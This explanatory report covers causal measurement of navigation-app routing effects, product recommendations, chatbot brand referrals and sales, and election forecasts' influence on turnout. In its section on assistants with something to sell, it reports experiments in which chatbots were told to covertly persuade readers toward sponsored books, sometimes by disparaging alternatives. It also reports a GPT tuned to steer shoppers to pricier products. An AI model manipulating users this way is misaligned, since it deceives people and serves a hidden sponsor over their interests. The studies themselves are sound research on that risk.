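Averaging ten cities whose variations are independent reduces it to 0.17 percent, so 0.35 percent would be about two standard errors from zero.

The researchers used a *hierarchical Bayesian* model, which treats the effects in the ten cities as different but related. The spread of results across all ten determines how much weight an unusual result gets. The model handles different hours of the day in the same way. This gives less noisy answers than analysing each city alone, and it doesn't require assuming that all ten had the same effect, which is probably false.

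In the simplest version of such a model, the estimate for a city is

$$w \times \text{city's own result} + (1 - w) \times \text{average of all cities}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

where $\tau$ is how much the true effects typically differ between cities and $SE$ is the standard error of the city's own result. Suppose one city shows a gain of 4 percent, the average is 2 percent, and $\tau$ is 1 percent. If the city's standard error is also 1 percent, $w$ is one half and the model's estimate is 3 percent. With a standard error of 0.5 percent, $w$ is 0.8 and the estimate is 3.6 percent. This is useful when people want to know which city gained most, because the highest of ten noisy results is usually high partly by luck.

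A Bayesian analysis gives a probability distribution for each effect. If the model is right, researchers can use the distribution to say, for example, that an effect has a 95 percent chance of lying between two values. That range would be much too narrow if the model treated every hour or road segment as independent, just as it would be if a study of 21 ChatGPT outages treated thousands of stocks as independent. The number of separate days and cities limits the trial's precision.

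### Limits of the trial

On the control days, everyone still had the normal Google Maps, so the 0.35 percent is the effect of one routing rule relative to another. It doesn't measure the effect of Google Maps as a whole, which could be making traffic much better or somewhat worse than it would be with no navigation apps. A long outage of Google Maps would come closer to that comparison, though many drivers would open another app or follow routes they remember.

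The trial also can't show what would happen if Google diverted 20 percent of trips instead of 2 percent. In the two-road example, diverting the first few hundred cars improves traffic, but diverting more makes it worse. A real side street may have room for far fewer.

Faster roads tend to attract more driving, an effect called *induced demand*. Alexandre Bayen of UC Berkeley, a co-author of the trial, told SFGate that a very successful intervention would bring traffic back to where it started, which is why "we only operated at the margin". A daily switchback would miss this effect if people respond to faster roads over months. They would drive more on days both with and without the intervention, so the extra traffic would cancel out when researchers compare the two.

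Google ran the trial on its own product. It chose the cities partly for their congestion, so a less congested city might gain less. The averages cover all traffic, so they don't show how the diverted drivers fared. An alternative route with a similar expected time might still be a minute slower. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the city authorities.

Still, the main result is believable. Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning at UCLA who wasn't involved, called it a "pretty nice empirical illustration of a longstanding idea". The design handles the shared roads properly. Strict daily alternation would, if anything, understate the effect where drivers keep using the new routes.

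### Simulating a city without apps

A simulation can include the scenario the trial lacked, in which nobody uses a navigation app. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from vehicles' GPS records and requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of vehicles following one service's routes from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points, repeating each step ten times with different vehicles. Comparing whole simulated cities includes the effects on drivers who don't use the app.

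At high adoption, traffic concentrated on fewer roads. The number of road segments in use rose very slightly until adoption reached a threshold somewhere between 25 and 50 percent, then fell. When everyone followed the app, it was 12 to 14 percent lower than with no app in Florence, 4 to 7 percent lower in Milan and 10 to 14 percent lower in Rome. Highways and other major roads make up about 6 percent of the network, but their share of carbon dioxide emissions in Florence rose from 18 to 36 percent.

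The effect on total emissions depended on the city and on how heavy traffic was. In light traffic, apps usually reduced emissions, though Google Maps raised them by 2.4 percent in Rome. In heavy traffic, low adoption reduced emissions in every city. In Rome, Google Maps reduced emissions most at 40 percent adoption, but at high adoption it raised them 2.2 percent above the level with no app, and Bing Maps raised them by 9.1 percent. In Milan, the reductions did not reverse as adoption grew, and Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22 percent at full adoption. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that apps in Rome sent cars onto major roads that were already full, while major roads in Milan had spare capacity.

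A further simulation on an invented street grid helps explain why. When all cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling even as more cars took the same routes. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the reductions levelled off because the fastest routes for both streams met at the same junctions. Sending more cars down the same roads is therefore harmless, or even useful, until those roads run out of capacity.

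*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) also finds that live routing works best when a moderate share of drivers follow it. In its simulation, traffic improved when 30 to 60 percent did. The paper models jams as spreading from road to road like an infectious disease, and by that measure 40 percent was best.

These thresholds depend on what the simulated drivers do without an app. Cornacchia and colleagues multiplied each road's travel time by a random number between 1 and 5 and had these drivers take the route that then looked fastest, so a driver might treat a two-minute street as if it took eight. Other ranges gave similar results, but nobody knows how people who had never used an app would drive today. The researchers also requested the apps' routes for future dates to keep real accidents out of the simulation, so the routes were based on typical traffic and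 didn't account for the jams they caused. A real app would send some drivers around those jams, which should make traffic less concentrated, unless delays in its information set off the swings described earlier. Cornacchia and colleagues think leaving out this feedback makes their estimates too low, but it could just as well make them too high.

### Google's simulation of Salt Lake City

Google's own earlier estimate was much more favourable. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues (2021) simulated a day in December 2020 in Salt Lake City, with up to 137,000 trips an hour. In the baseline, every vehicle followed routes that drivers had taken, according to phone location records. They then gave the fastest route, based on current traffic in the simulation, to a random group of drivers about as large as the number of people requesting directions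 from Google Maps. Those drivers saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their carbon dioxide emissions. The ones whose route changed saved 12.5 percent of their travel time and 3.4 percent of their emissions.

The averages exclude everyone else on the road. In the two-road example, when 10 percent of drivers use the app, a user who leaves the main road saves 7.5 minutes, while someone already on the back road loses 2.5. Counting only the drivers who switch would greatly exaggerate the benefit to the city.

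The comparison also favours the app because the app chose routes to suit the simulated traffic, whereas real drivers had chosen theirs to suit the real traffic. Simulated trip times typically differed from real ones by 17 percent at quiet times and 25 percent at the peak. If the simulation put a jam on a street that was clear in reality, drivers who had used that street appeared to have chosen badly, and the app appeared to do better by avoiding it.

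Other features of the study may have made its estimate of the savings too low. Some drivers in the baseline were probably using navigation already, and the simulated app couldn't change a route during a trip. Traffic was also lighter than usual because of the pandemic. Arora and colleagues expected larger savings as congestion returned, but the results for Rome suggest that whether savings grow with congestion depends on how many people use the app.

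### Why the results shouldn't be averaged

| Source | What it compares | Whose outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-city trial | Two versions of Google Maps | Traffic on all affected segments | Speed 0.35 percent higher |
| Arora and colleagues | App's routes and drivers' usual routes | Only drivers given the app's routes | Travel time 6.5 percent shorter |
| Cornacchia and colleagues, heavy traffic | High adoption and no adoption | All simulated vehicles | Emissions from 22 percent lower to 9.1 percent higher |

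An average of these results would not measure any particular effect, because each result has a different counterfactual and the Salt Lake City figure leaves out most of the traffic.

Pooling would also give the simulations too much weight. A standard meta-analysis gives more weight to precise estimates, and the ten runs at each adoption rate in the Italian study barely differed. But those runs varied only in which vehicles used the app. They shared the same assumptions about drivers, so their agreement doesn't show whether those assumptions are right. The ten-city trial looks less precise because its results include the effects of real weather, accidents and changes in demand, but it is better evidence.

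The trial would be more useful as a test of the simulations. Researchers could apply the same penalty to the same hundred segments in a simulation of Atlanta or Los Angeles and check whether speeds rise as much as they did on the real roads. If they do, there would be more reason to trust the simulator's estimate of what would happen without the app, although it is much easier to predict the effect of a change to 2 percent of trips than of a change to most of them.

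## Product recommendations, web visits and sales

An online shop can find out what happens without its recommendations by hiding them from a random group of visitors and comparing what the two groups look at and buy. Few shops publish such experiments, though, and the usual figures come from counting clicks, a method that attributes roughly 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity and revenue to recommendations.

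Someone who clicks on a recommended product might have visited its page without the recommendation. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of someone who comes to Amazon for winter gloves, sees a hat recommended beside them and clicks on it. That person may have wanted a hat anyway and would have searched for one. This must happen often, because shops base their recommendations on which products the same customers tend to buy.

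Counting clicks can also miss a chatbot's influence. Suppose a chatbot suggests a Garmin watch, and the next day the user searches for Garmin on Google and buys one. Most shops use *last-click attribution*, which credits a sale to the last link the buyer followed, so they would credit this sale to Google.

### Sudden surges on Amazon

Sharma and colleagues studied the browsing of 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. Between September 2013 and May 2014 these people made 23 million visits to Amazon product pages. Codes in Amazon's web addresses show whether a visitor clicked on a recommendation or came directly, by searching or browsing. About 30 percent of the visits came from recommendations.

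The researchers looked for products whose visits suddenly jumped, because a jump means many more people see the same recommendations. But whatever causes the jump can also raise interest in the recommended products. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television in January 2013, some viewers who looked it up on Amazon clicked through to his older books. They might have searched for those books after the show even without the recommendations.

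Sharma and colleagues therefore used only surges during which direct visits to the recommended products stayed roughly flat. If nobody is searching more for the hat, interest in hats probably hasn't changed, and any extra clicks on it come from the extra people who saw the recommendation. In the language of the earlier sections, the surge is an instrumental variable. The estimate of how often a recommendation causes a click is

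$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\text{extra clicks on the recommendation}}{\text{extra visits to the product's page}}$$

In an invented example, a page for gloves normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of the visitors click on the recommended hat. One day a celebrity wears the gloves, and the page gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks on the hat. Direct visits to the hat's page stay at 40. The estimated share of visitors who click because of the recommendation is $(42-12)/(1{,}100-100)$, or 3 percent. On a normal day, the recommendation therefore causes about 3 of the 12 clicks. The other 9 come from people who would have found the hat without it.

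The real figures were similar. Sharma and colleagues found 4,774 surges, affecting 4,126 products, in which visits reached at least five times their usual level. About 90 percent of these surges passed the test for flat demand. The estimated rate was about 3 percent, which implies that at least 75 percent of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them.

The "at least" depends on people who arrive in a surge being as willing to click on recommendations as ordinary visitors. If a crowd comes to look at one famous pair of gloves and leaves, the estimate will be too low. Sharma and colleagues found that surge visitors were, if anything, more interested in the type of product than ordinary visitors, which is somewhat reassuring. A discount could also cause a surge and make everything else on the page look expensive, but they checked 30 products by hand and found no noticeable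 price changes. The estimate also depends on how strict the flat-demand test is. With the loosest version, the rate was about 4 percent, which in the invented example would mean that the recommendation caused a third of the clicks. Stricter versions tend to select products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the rate.

Other errors make recommendations look more influential than they are. The test for flat demand allowed direct visits to vary by up to 30 percent of the surge. If the gloves gained 100 visits, direct visits to the hat could rise from 10 to 40 and still count as flat. The method also estimates what would happen if only one recommendation disappeared. If Amazon removed all of them, shoppers would get used to searching and find more products that way.

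Applying the one-quarter figure to all of Amazon's recommendations suggests that they caused about 8 percent of visits. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with a similar result. A Latin American shopping site showed recommendations to some of 600,000 participants and hid them from the rest, and the recommendations raised page views by 5 to 9 percent. The sites differ, so the agreement could be partly luck, but it makes the 30 percent estimate from counting clicks hard to defend. These figures don't measure sales. The toolbar couldn't identify purchases because Amazon encrypts its purchase pages.

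### When a chatbot names a brand

Since August 2024, ChatGPT has included links to shops in some of its answers. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) used Google Analytics records from 973 shopping websites to study what people did after following these links. In the first year, ChatGPT accounted for less than 0.2 percent of visits to these sites and about 50,000 purchases, compared with 164 million through other channels. After adjusting for differences between websites, devices and months, visitors from ordinary Google results were 13 percent more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, and visitors from social media adverts were 53 percent less likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT.

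These comparisons describe who arrives by each route. Someone who clicks on a shop's email is often already a customer, so a high rate of buying doesn't show that the email caused the purchases. Visitors from ChatGPT became more likely to buy over the year, but they spent less per order. Kaiser and Schulze suggest that people were getting better at using ChatGPT, since the same pattern appears on websites with younger visitors. They also warn that last-click records understate ChatGPT's role because they miss cases like the Garmin watch.

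Iannelli and Ai (2026) tried to measure that hidden route in *From Prompt to Purchase*. Both work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells this kind of measurement. They had browsing records from people in two English-speaking countries who had agreed to share them, and the same people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The paper does not disclose the number of people, for commercial reasons.

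For each brand in an answer, the study checked whether, in the next seven days, the user searched for it on Google or visited its website or a retailer's page for it. It then subtracted how often the same user had done so in comparable weeks starting 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer. A small language model separated recommendations from passing mentions. The main results cover users who had shown no sign of interest in the brand in the week before the answer.

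| Action in the next seven days | Earlier weeks (percent) | After a recommendation (percent) | Rise after a recommendation (points) | Rise after a passing mention (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Visited its website | 3.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Visited a retailer's page for it | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Leaving out existing customers matters a lot because many mentions are of brands people already use, as when someone asks about a Netflix download. When every mention is included, visits to the brand's own site were already 1.68 points above normal in the three days before the answer. Adjusting for this earlier rise and for changes in visits to similar brands cuts the apparent effect on those visits from 2.37 points to about 0.5.

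Someone who asks a chatbot about running watches will probably look at running watches regardless of the answer. Iannelli and Ai therefore compared each recommended brand with similar brands missing from the same answer. Where this comparison was possible, searches rose by 4.4 points for the named brand and 0.6 points for the others. Visits to brand websites rose by 2.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. Visits to retailers' pages rose by 0.8 and 0.3 points, which are too close to be sure of a difference.

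This comparison is the best part of the study, but the brands in an answer aren't chosen at random. If a user asks for a watch with good maps and long battery life, the chatbot names the brands known for those features, which are also the ones the user was most likely to find without help. Or a friend may have praised Garmin that morning, prompting both the question and the search. When the user hadn't named the brand first, the rises were smaller but still clear, at 3.4 points for searches and 2.2 for visits to the brand's website. This makes a friend's recommendation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

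The paper also reports that the effects on searches and website visits get larger when the required period without contact is four weeks instead of one. This is weak support because the four weeks cover all the earlier weeks used for comparison, so the baseline is zero by construction and every later visit counts as a rise.

ChatGPT's recommendations raised searches by 6.6 points and Gemini's by 1.5, but there was no significant difference among people who used both. The overall gap may arise because ChatGPT's users seem to be more active online in general, rather than because ChatGPT is more persuasive. When a training fault made ChatGPT mention fantasy creatures for no reason in 2026, its users were about three times as likely as Gemini's to look up a creature their chatbot had mentioned.

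The study's data contain no purchases, so they don't support all that its title implies. As a rough estimate, 10,000 recommendations would lead about 240 more people to visit the brand's website. Websites in Kaiser and Schulze's data turned an average of 3.3 percent of visits into sales, and at that rate the 240 visitors would make about eight purchases. That rate may not hold here, because people who have just read a recommendation might be much keener to buy than the average visitor, or only curious.

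### Randomised experiments in a shop

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Unlike the clickstream study, it had random assignment and sales records. Detailed sales data were available for five of the experiments. One author worked for the platform and two were consultants to it.

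| Use of AI | What the control group had | Change in sales (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | 16.3 |
| Rewriting search queries | Basic translation | 2.9 |
| Writing product descriptions | The existing description, if any | 2.1 |
| Writing marketing messages | Messages by staff | 1.6 (not significant) |
| Rewriting titles of Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | −4.5 (not significant) |

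The chatbot's measured effect depends heavily on the control group. Customers who got the chatbot spent 16.3 percent more (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 28 percent) than customers who asked a question and learned that nobody would answer it. When the platform compared the chatbot with human staff, the difference was 3.7 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the 16.3 percent seems to come from getting any answer at all.

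The extra sales came from more people buying, with no detectable change in how much each buyer spent. Customers who had bought little before gained the most. Fang and colleagues also checked whether AI led people to buy things they regretted. Returns and ratings got no worse, and returns fell by 3.9 percent with the AI descriptions, although some disappointed customers don't return what they bought.

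They estimate that four of these uses together add about $5 of sales per customer per year, which is probably too high for an average customer. The chatbot accounts for about $1.30 to $1.60 of this. That figure assumes a customer consults the chatbot every two months, but the experiment included only people who had chosen to ask a question. Search accounts for another $2.63, but the platform tested it only on users of Arabic, Japanese and Polish because its existing translation worked poorly for them.

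The experiments measure the effect of adding AI to part of the shop, much as the ChatGPT outages let researchers measure the effect of access to ChatGPT. They don't show what happens to a particular product when a chatbot recommends it.

### Whose sales go up

Suppose a shop starts recommending a pair of headphones and sells 100 more pairs in a month. Of those 100 buyers, 60 would otherwise have bought a different pair from the same shop, and 25 would have gone to a rival. Another 10 would have bought headphones the following month, and 5 would never have bought any. The manufacturer gains 100 sales and the shop gains 40. All shops together gain 15 that month, but only 5 over the two months.

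All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A manufacturer deciding whether to pay for the recommendation cares about the 100. The 5 is the hardest to measure, and it is the number needed to tell whether AI makes people consume more.

Fang and colleagues' sales figures are closest to the shop's 40. The figures total each customer's spending in the part of the shop under test, so a switch from one product to another there cancels out. The researchers also found no significant change in purchases elsewhere on the platform, though they couldn't publish those figures. Because they had no data on rival shops and couldn't tell whether customers were just buying sooner, they say they can't attribute the gains to a larger market.

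The brand study also can't show whether the named brand took visits from other brands. Visits to the unnamed brands didn't fall, but the comparison included only brands that the user had shown no recent interest in, and their visits could hardly go lower. It left out the brand that the user normally buys, which is the one most likely to lose visits.

Companies sometimes give figures without a proper counterfactual. According to The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its AI assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35 percent more than those who didn't. People with a long shopping list have more reason to ask an assistant for help, so some of that gap would exist even if Sparky had no effect.

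### Assistants with something to sell

A chatbot company or a shop may want its assistant to favour products whose makers pay for it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well this works. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The readers believed they would receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading language models.

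| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book (percent) | Detection score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7 | 9.5 |

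The detection score is the average share of the books a person named as promoted that were in fact promoted, with zero for anyone who noticed no promotion. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no better than the others on average, and people choosing freely would have picked one about 20 percent of the time. Talking to a chatbot made little difference in itself. When the chatbot was told to persuade, about 34 more in every 100 choices went to a sponsored book than when it only listed those books first. Labels and a warning reduced this effect, but the reduction could be due to chance.

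The chatbots praised sponsored books, but making the alternatives look less appealing seems to have influenced readers more. Readers chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the model added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. Readers who were easy to persuade might also have led the model to use these tactics more.

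This experiment separates switching between products from changes in total demand unusually well. Everyone chose exactly one book, so any gain for sponsored books was a loss for others. Each person could then keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbots greatly changed which books people chose but had no detectable effect on how many people preferred a book to a dollar. But with about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

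When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had chosen to keep their book still did. The books were free to them and well liked, so a poor choice did little harm. People might resist persuasion more if they were spending their own money on a laptop, although investors also followed a chatbot towards the worse of two funds.

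An assistant can also raise spending by steering people to more expensive products. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, randomly assigned shoppers in a laboratory to ordinary search, GPT, Gemini or a version of GPT designed to promote expensive products. Shoppers spent more with all three chatbots than with search, and most with the customised GPT. Zac and Gal attribute this to subtle wording and more exposure to premium brands. ProMarket reports that the chatbots directed people to established brands at higher prices without a clear improvement in quality. If people buy an 80-dollar kettle instead of a 50-dollar one, revenue rises but the number of kettles sold does not. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, more people bought and the average order stayed the same.

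### Measuring a platform's power to steer

Regulators might want to compare how much influence different platforms have, without first working out which products compete in which market. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure for this. *Performative power* is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause through a given set of actions, such as the ways it could rank products. In symbols,

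$$P = \sup_{a \in A}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big[d(z_i,\, z_i^{a})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, $z_i$ is what user $i$ does now, and $z_i^{a}$ is what the same user would do if the platform took action $a$ from the set $A$. The function $d$ measures the difference between $z_i$ and $z_i^{a}$, $E$ is the expected value, and sup (supremum) gives the size of the largest effect across the actions in $A$.

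Suppose a video site changes its ranking, and half its users watch ten more minutes of news a day while the other half watch ten minutes less. Average viewing hasn't changed, so an ordinary trial would show an average effect of zero. The average distance is ten minutes, because changes in opposite directions don't cancel. Performative power therefore measures how much a platform changes individual users' behavior, even when total demand stays the same.

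Researchers can't test every possible action, but $P$ is the largest effect any action could have, so it must be at least as large as the effect of any one they test. In the e-book experiment, let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$ chooses a sponsored book and 0 otherwise. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the average $z_i$ by 0.344 compared with neutral descriptions, so the chatbot's performative power over these readers was at least 0.344.

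Hardt and colleagues show how to get such minimums from existing studies of where items appear on a page. In one study of search adverts, a better position added 0.0048 clicks per display, a rise of 21 percent. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.344 from the book experiment, because most people who see an advert never click on it, while everyone in the book experiment had to choose something. The result always depends on which users, actions and behaviour the researcher picks.

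A platform can predict clicks better by learning what people like or by nudging them towards habits that are easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that nudging gains the platform little if its performative power is low. In their economic model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each user, and competition between just two firms with identical services can reduce that power to zero. Real chatbots and shops aren't identical, and switching takes some effort, so competition probably limits their power less than it does in the model.

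Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that investigators can use the measure to assess what a platform could do or to quantify the effect of what it has already done. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied it to online search in *An Engine Not a Camera*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results in the background to imitate changes to the search engine's ranking. From tens of thousands of clicks, the researchers estimated how much traffic a website loses when its link moves down the page. They used the results to discuss the European Union's case against Google for favouring its own shopping service.

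The extension creates its own random variation without help from the search company. Sharma and colleagues instead had to find surges in visits that happened to leave interest in other products unchanged. A similar extension could reorder the products in a chatbot's answer, or swap one suitable brand for another. This would show how many visits each brand gains from being named, without assuming that the chatbot picks brands at random. To measure sales as well, the researchers would need participants to share their receipts.

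## Election forecasts, chatbots and political opinion

Because ballots are secret, researchers who study forecasts and chatbots in politics rely mostly on surveys, staged elections and official counts. There is good evidence from real elections that fewer people vote once they know who has won. The evidence that people vote for a candidate because they expect that candidate to win is much weaker. The chatbot experiments measured people's stated opinions, not their votes.

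### Switching sides and staying home

A forecast can lead some people to back the expected winner (*bandwagon* voting) and others to back the expected loser (*underdog* voting). Simon's 1954 paper dealt with both reactions. A forecast can also lead people to stay home because the result seems settled.

Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, of whom 5,200 prefer candidate A and 4,800 prefer candidate B. A newspaper then predicts that A will win.

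| Reaction to the forecast | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 4,800 | 52.0 |
| 200 of B's supporters switch to A | 5,400 | 4,600 | 54.0 |
| 200 of A's supporters switch to B | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50.0 |
| 500 of A's supporters stay home | 4,700 | 4,800 | 49.5 |
| 500 of B's supporters stay home | 5,200 | 4,300 | 54.7 |
| 5 percent of each side stays home | 4,940 | 4,560 | 52.0 |

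This forecast becomes self-fulfilling if people vote for the expected winner (bandwagon voting) and self-defeating if they vote for the expected loser (underdog voting). Voters who stay home can have either effect. If A's supporters grow complacent, A can lose an election that A would have won had the newspaper not published the forecast, and if B's supporters give up, A wins by more. When both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, the result matches the forecast, and the change in 500 people's behaviour is visible only in the turnout figures.

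A standard formula for the decision to vote, from Riker and Ordeshook (1968), explains why a forecast might affect turnout. A person votes if

$$P \times B + D > C$$

where $P$ is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, $B$ is the benefit of winning, $D$ is the sense of civic duty and $C$ is the cost of voting. A forecast that the race is nearly over lowers $P$. In a national election the true $P$ is close to zero anyway, so a forecast can matter only if people have a much vaguer idea of whether their vote counts.

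### Vote shares and win probabilities

Election forecasters used to report mainly the share of the vote they expected. Sites such as FiveThirtyEight made it common to report a candidate's chance of winning instead, which is usually a far more lopsided number. If a forecaster expects a share of $\mu$ percent, with a typical error of $\sigma$ points, the chance of winning a two-candidate race is

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - 50}{\sigma}\right)$$

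where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an expected share of 55 percent and a typical error of 4.4 points, the chance is 87 percent. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the error is only 2.2 points will publish 99 percent. That's an easy mistake to make, because the true error of polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how people react to forecasts of vote share and of the chance of winning. They showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared the participant's views. The forecast gave that candidate's expected vote share (between 45 and 55 percent), the matching chance of winning (between 13 and 87 percent), or both.

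People who saw only the chance of winning were more certain who would win, by 7 points on a 100-point scale, and expected a bigger victory. Those told that the candidate would get 55 percent of the vote expected 56.5 percent on average, while those given the equivalent 87 percent chance of winning expected 64.6 percent. Some people mistook the chance of winning for the vote share. Of those who saw only the chance, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within one point of it. If the same proportion made this mistake when the chance was 87 percent, that would account for about a third of the eight-point gap, so most of the gap must have another cause.

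About 93 percent of people said they would vote, whichever forecast number they saw. But people can say this in a survey without giving anything up, so Westwood and colleagues ran a second experiment in which voting cost money.

### Paying a dollar to vote

In this experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of an election game. Each player started with 15 dollars and joined a random team every round. A vote cost 1 dollar and improved the team's chances. Players gained 2 dollars if their team won and lost 2 dollars if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning. They thought these numbers came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had picked both at random.

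Fewer people voted as the chance of winning moved further from 50 percent. Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower at 70 percent than at 50 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and 6.9 points lower at 90 percent (3.6 to 10.2). The expected vote share had no detectable effect, but the estimate is imprecise. It does not rule out a fall in turnout of up to about 2.5 points when a team leads with 55 percent, which is still well below the roughly 6 points estimated from the game for the matching 87 percent chance of winning.

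The main objection to applying these numbers to real elections is that the game leaves out civic duty. Winning was worth 4 dollars more than losing, so a player trying to make money should have paid for a vote only if it had more than a one-in-four chance of being decisive. Real voters vote for reasons unrelated to $P$, and a forecast shouldn't affect those reasons. The groups were also small, which makes a single vote matter more. Westwood and colleagues checked this by telling 238 other players that their group had anywhere from about 32 to 512 members, and the size made no detectable difference, but an electorate of millions is far outside that range.

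A second problem is that a drop in turnout can't change the winner unless it is larger among one candidate's supporters. In the game, players whose team was ahead and players whose team was behind were about equally discouraged, so its results alone suggest lower turnout but much the same outcome. The argument that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 therefore depends on her supporters having seen more of them. There's some evidence that they did, because the sites that published win probabilities had mostly liberal audiences. More than 30 percent of Democrats in a national survey expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit".

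Clinton lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 percent of the vote, which is about 1.5 percent of her supporters there. If forecasts had cut turnout among her supporters by 3.4 percent and left turnout among Donald Trump's unchanged, she would have lost the state because of them. If they had also cut turnout among Trump's supporters by 2 percent, she would have lost even without the forecasts. Nobody measured the effect on either group's turnout. *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* accepts that the research can't definitively show whether forecasts were decisive.

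Forecasts may also influence people who trade on elections. On the night of the 2018 midterms, FiveThirtyEight's live model misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House. Betting odds on the site PredictIt moved above 50 percent, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Westwood and colleagues interpret this as evidence that forecasts still have influence. However, traders could see the same partial counts as the model and may have misread them in the same way, so this may not be a true natural experiment.

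### Voting after the result is known

The best field evidence comes from French territories west of the mainland, including those in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Until 2005, they voted on the same Sunday as the mainland. French television announced the winner at 8 p.m. Paris time, when it was early afternoon in the Caribbean and morning in French Polynesia. The mainland has about 96 percent of the population, so later votes could almost never change the result. A reform then moved voting in these territories to Saturday.

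Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared the five western territories with four eastern ones, which had always voted before the result was known. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, turnout rose from 46 to 65 percent in the west and from 55 to 64 percent in the east. The difference-in-differences estimate is

$$(65 - 46) - (64 - 55) = 10 \text{ points}$$

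or 11 with unrounded figures. Other versions, which add the mainland or earlier elections, give between 6 and 18 points.

As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the comparison for parliamentary elections, where voters choose a local representative and the mainland's results shouldn't matter much. They found no significant change, but nine territories are too few for a precise test. The estimate was 4 points with a standard error of 5, which can't rule out an effect as large as the one in presidential elections. The size and timing of the rise in turnout in the west are still strong evidence that knowing the result kept people at home.

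An ordinary forecast should have a much smaller effect, since these voters knew the actual winner. Nearly half of the registered voters still turned out in 2002, when the contest was practically decided before most of them could vote, so civic duty, habit or the wish to be counted evidently matters a great deal.

Morton and colleagues also tested for bandwagon voting by checking whether the candidate who led on the mainland did better in the western territories when voters there knew who was ahead. Before the reform, each extra point of the leader's margin on the mainland was associated with an extra 1.2 points in the west. After it, each extra point was associated with 4 fewer points. They conclude that the announcements had produced a bandwagon. But the later figure rests on only four mainland results, from two elections with two rounds each, and a candidate who happened to be unpopular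 in the Caribbean could produce it. The data also can't distinguish people who switched to the winner from supporters of the loser who stayed home.

Belgian and Swiss media, which French law doesn't bind, now publish exit polls while people in France are still voting. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* compared turnout at different times of day in that year's presidential runoff with the first round and with earlier elections. Turnout fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points after the exit polls came out. Lack of enthusiasm for the two finalists would have lowered turnout all day, so the timing suggests that the polls caused the drop.

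Exit polls can also raise turnout. When Denmark held a referendum on royal succession in 2009, the proposal needed the support of 40 percent of the whole electorate, and an exit poll suggested it might fall short. Turnout rose in the final hours and the proposal passed. Some observers concluded that the poll had raised turnout enough to prevent the shortfall. *Exit polls and voter turnout* warns against that inference. People who expect an exit poll may wait for it before deciding whether to vote, so some evening voters could be people who would otherwise have voted in the morning. Comparing turnout before and after publication would then exaggerate the poll's effect.

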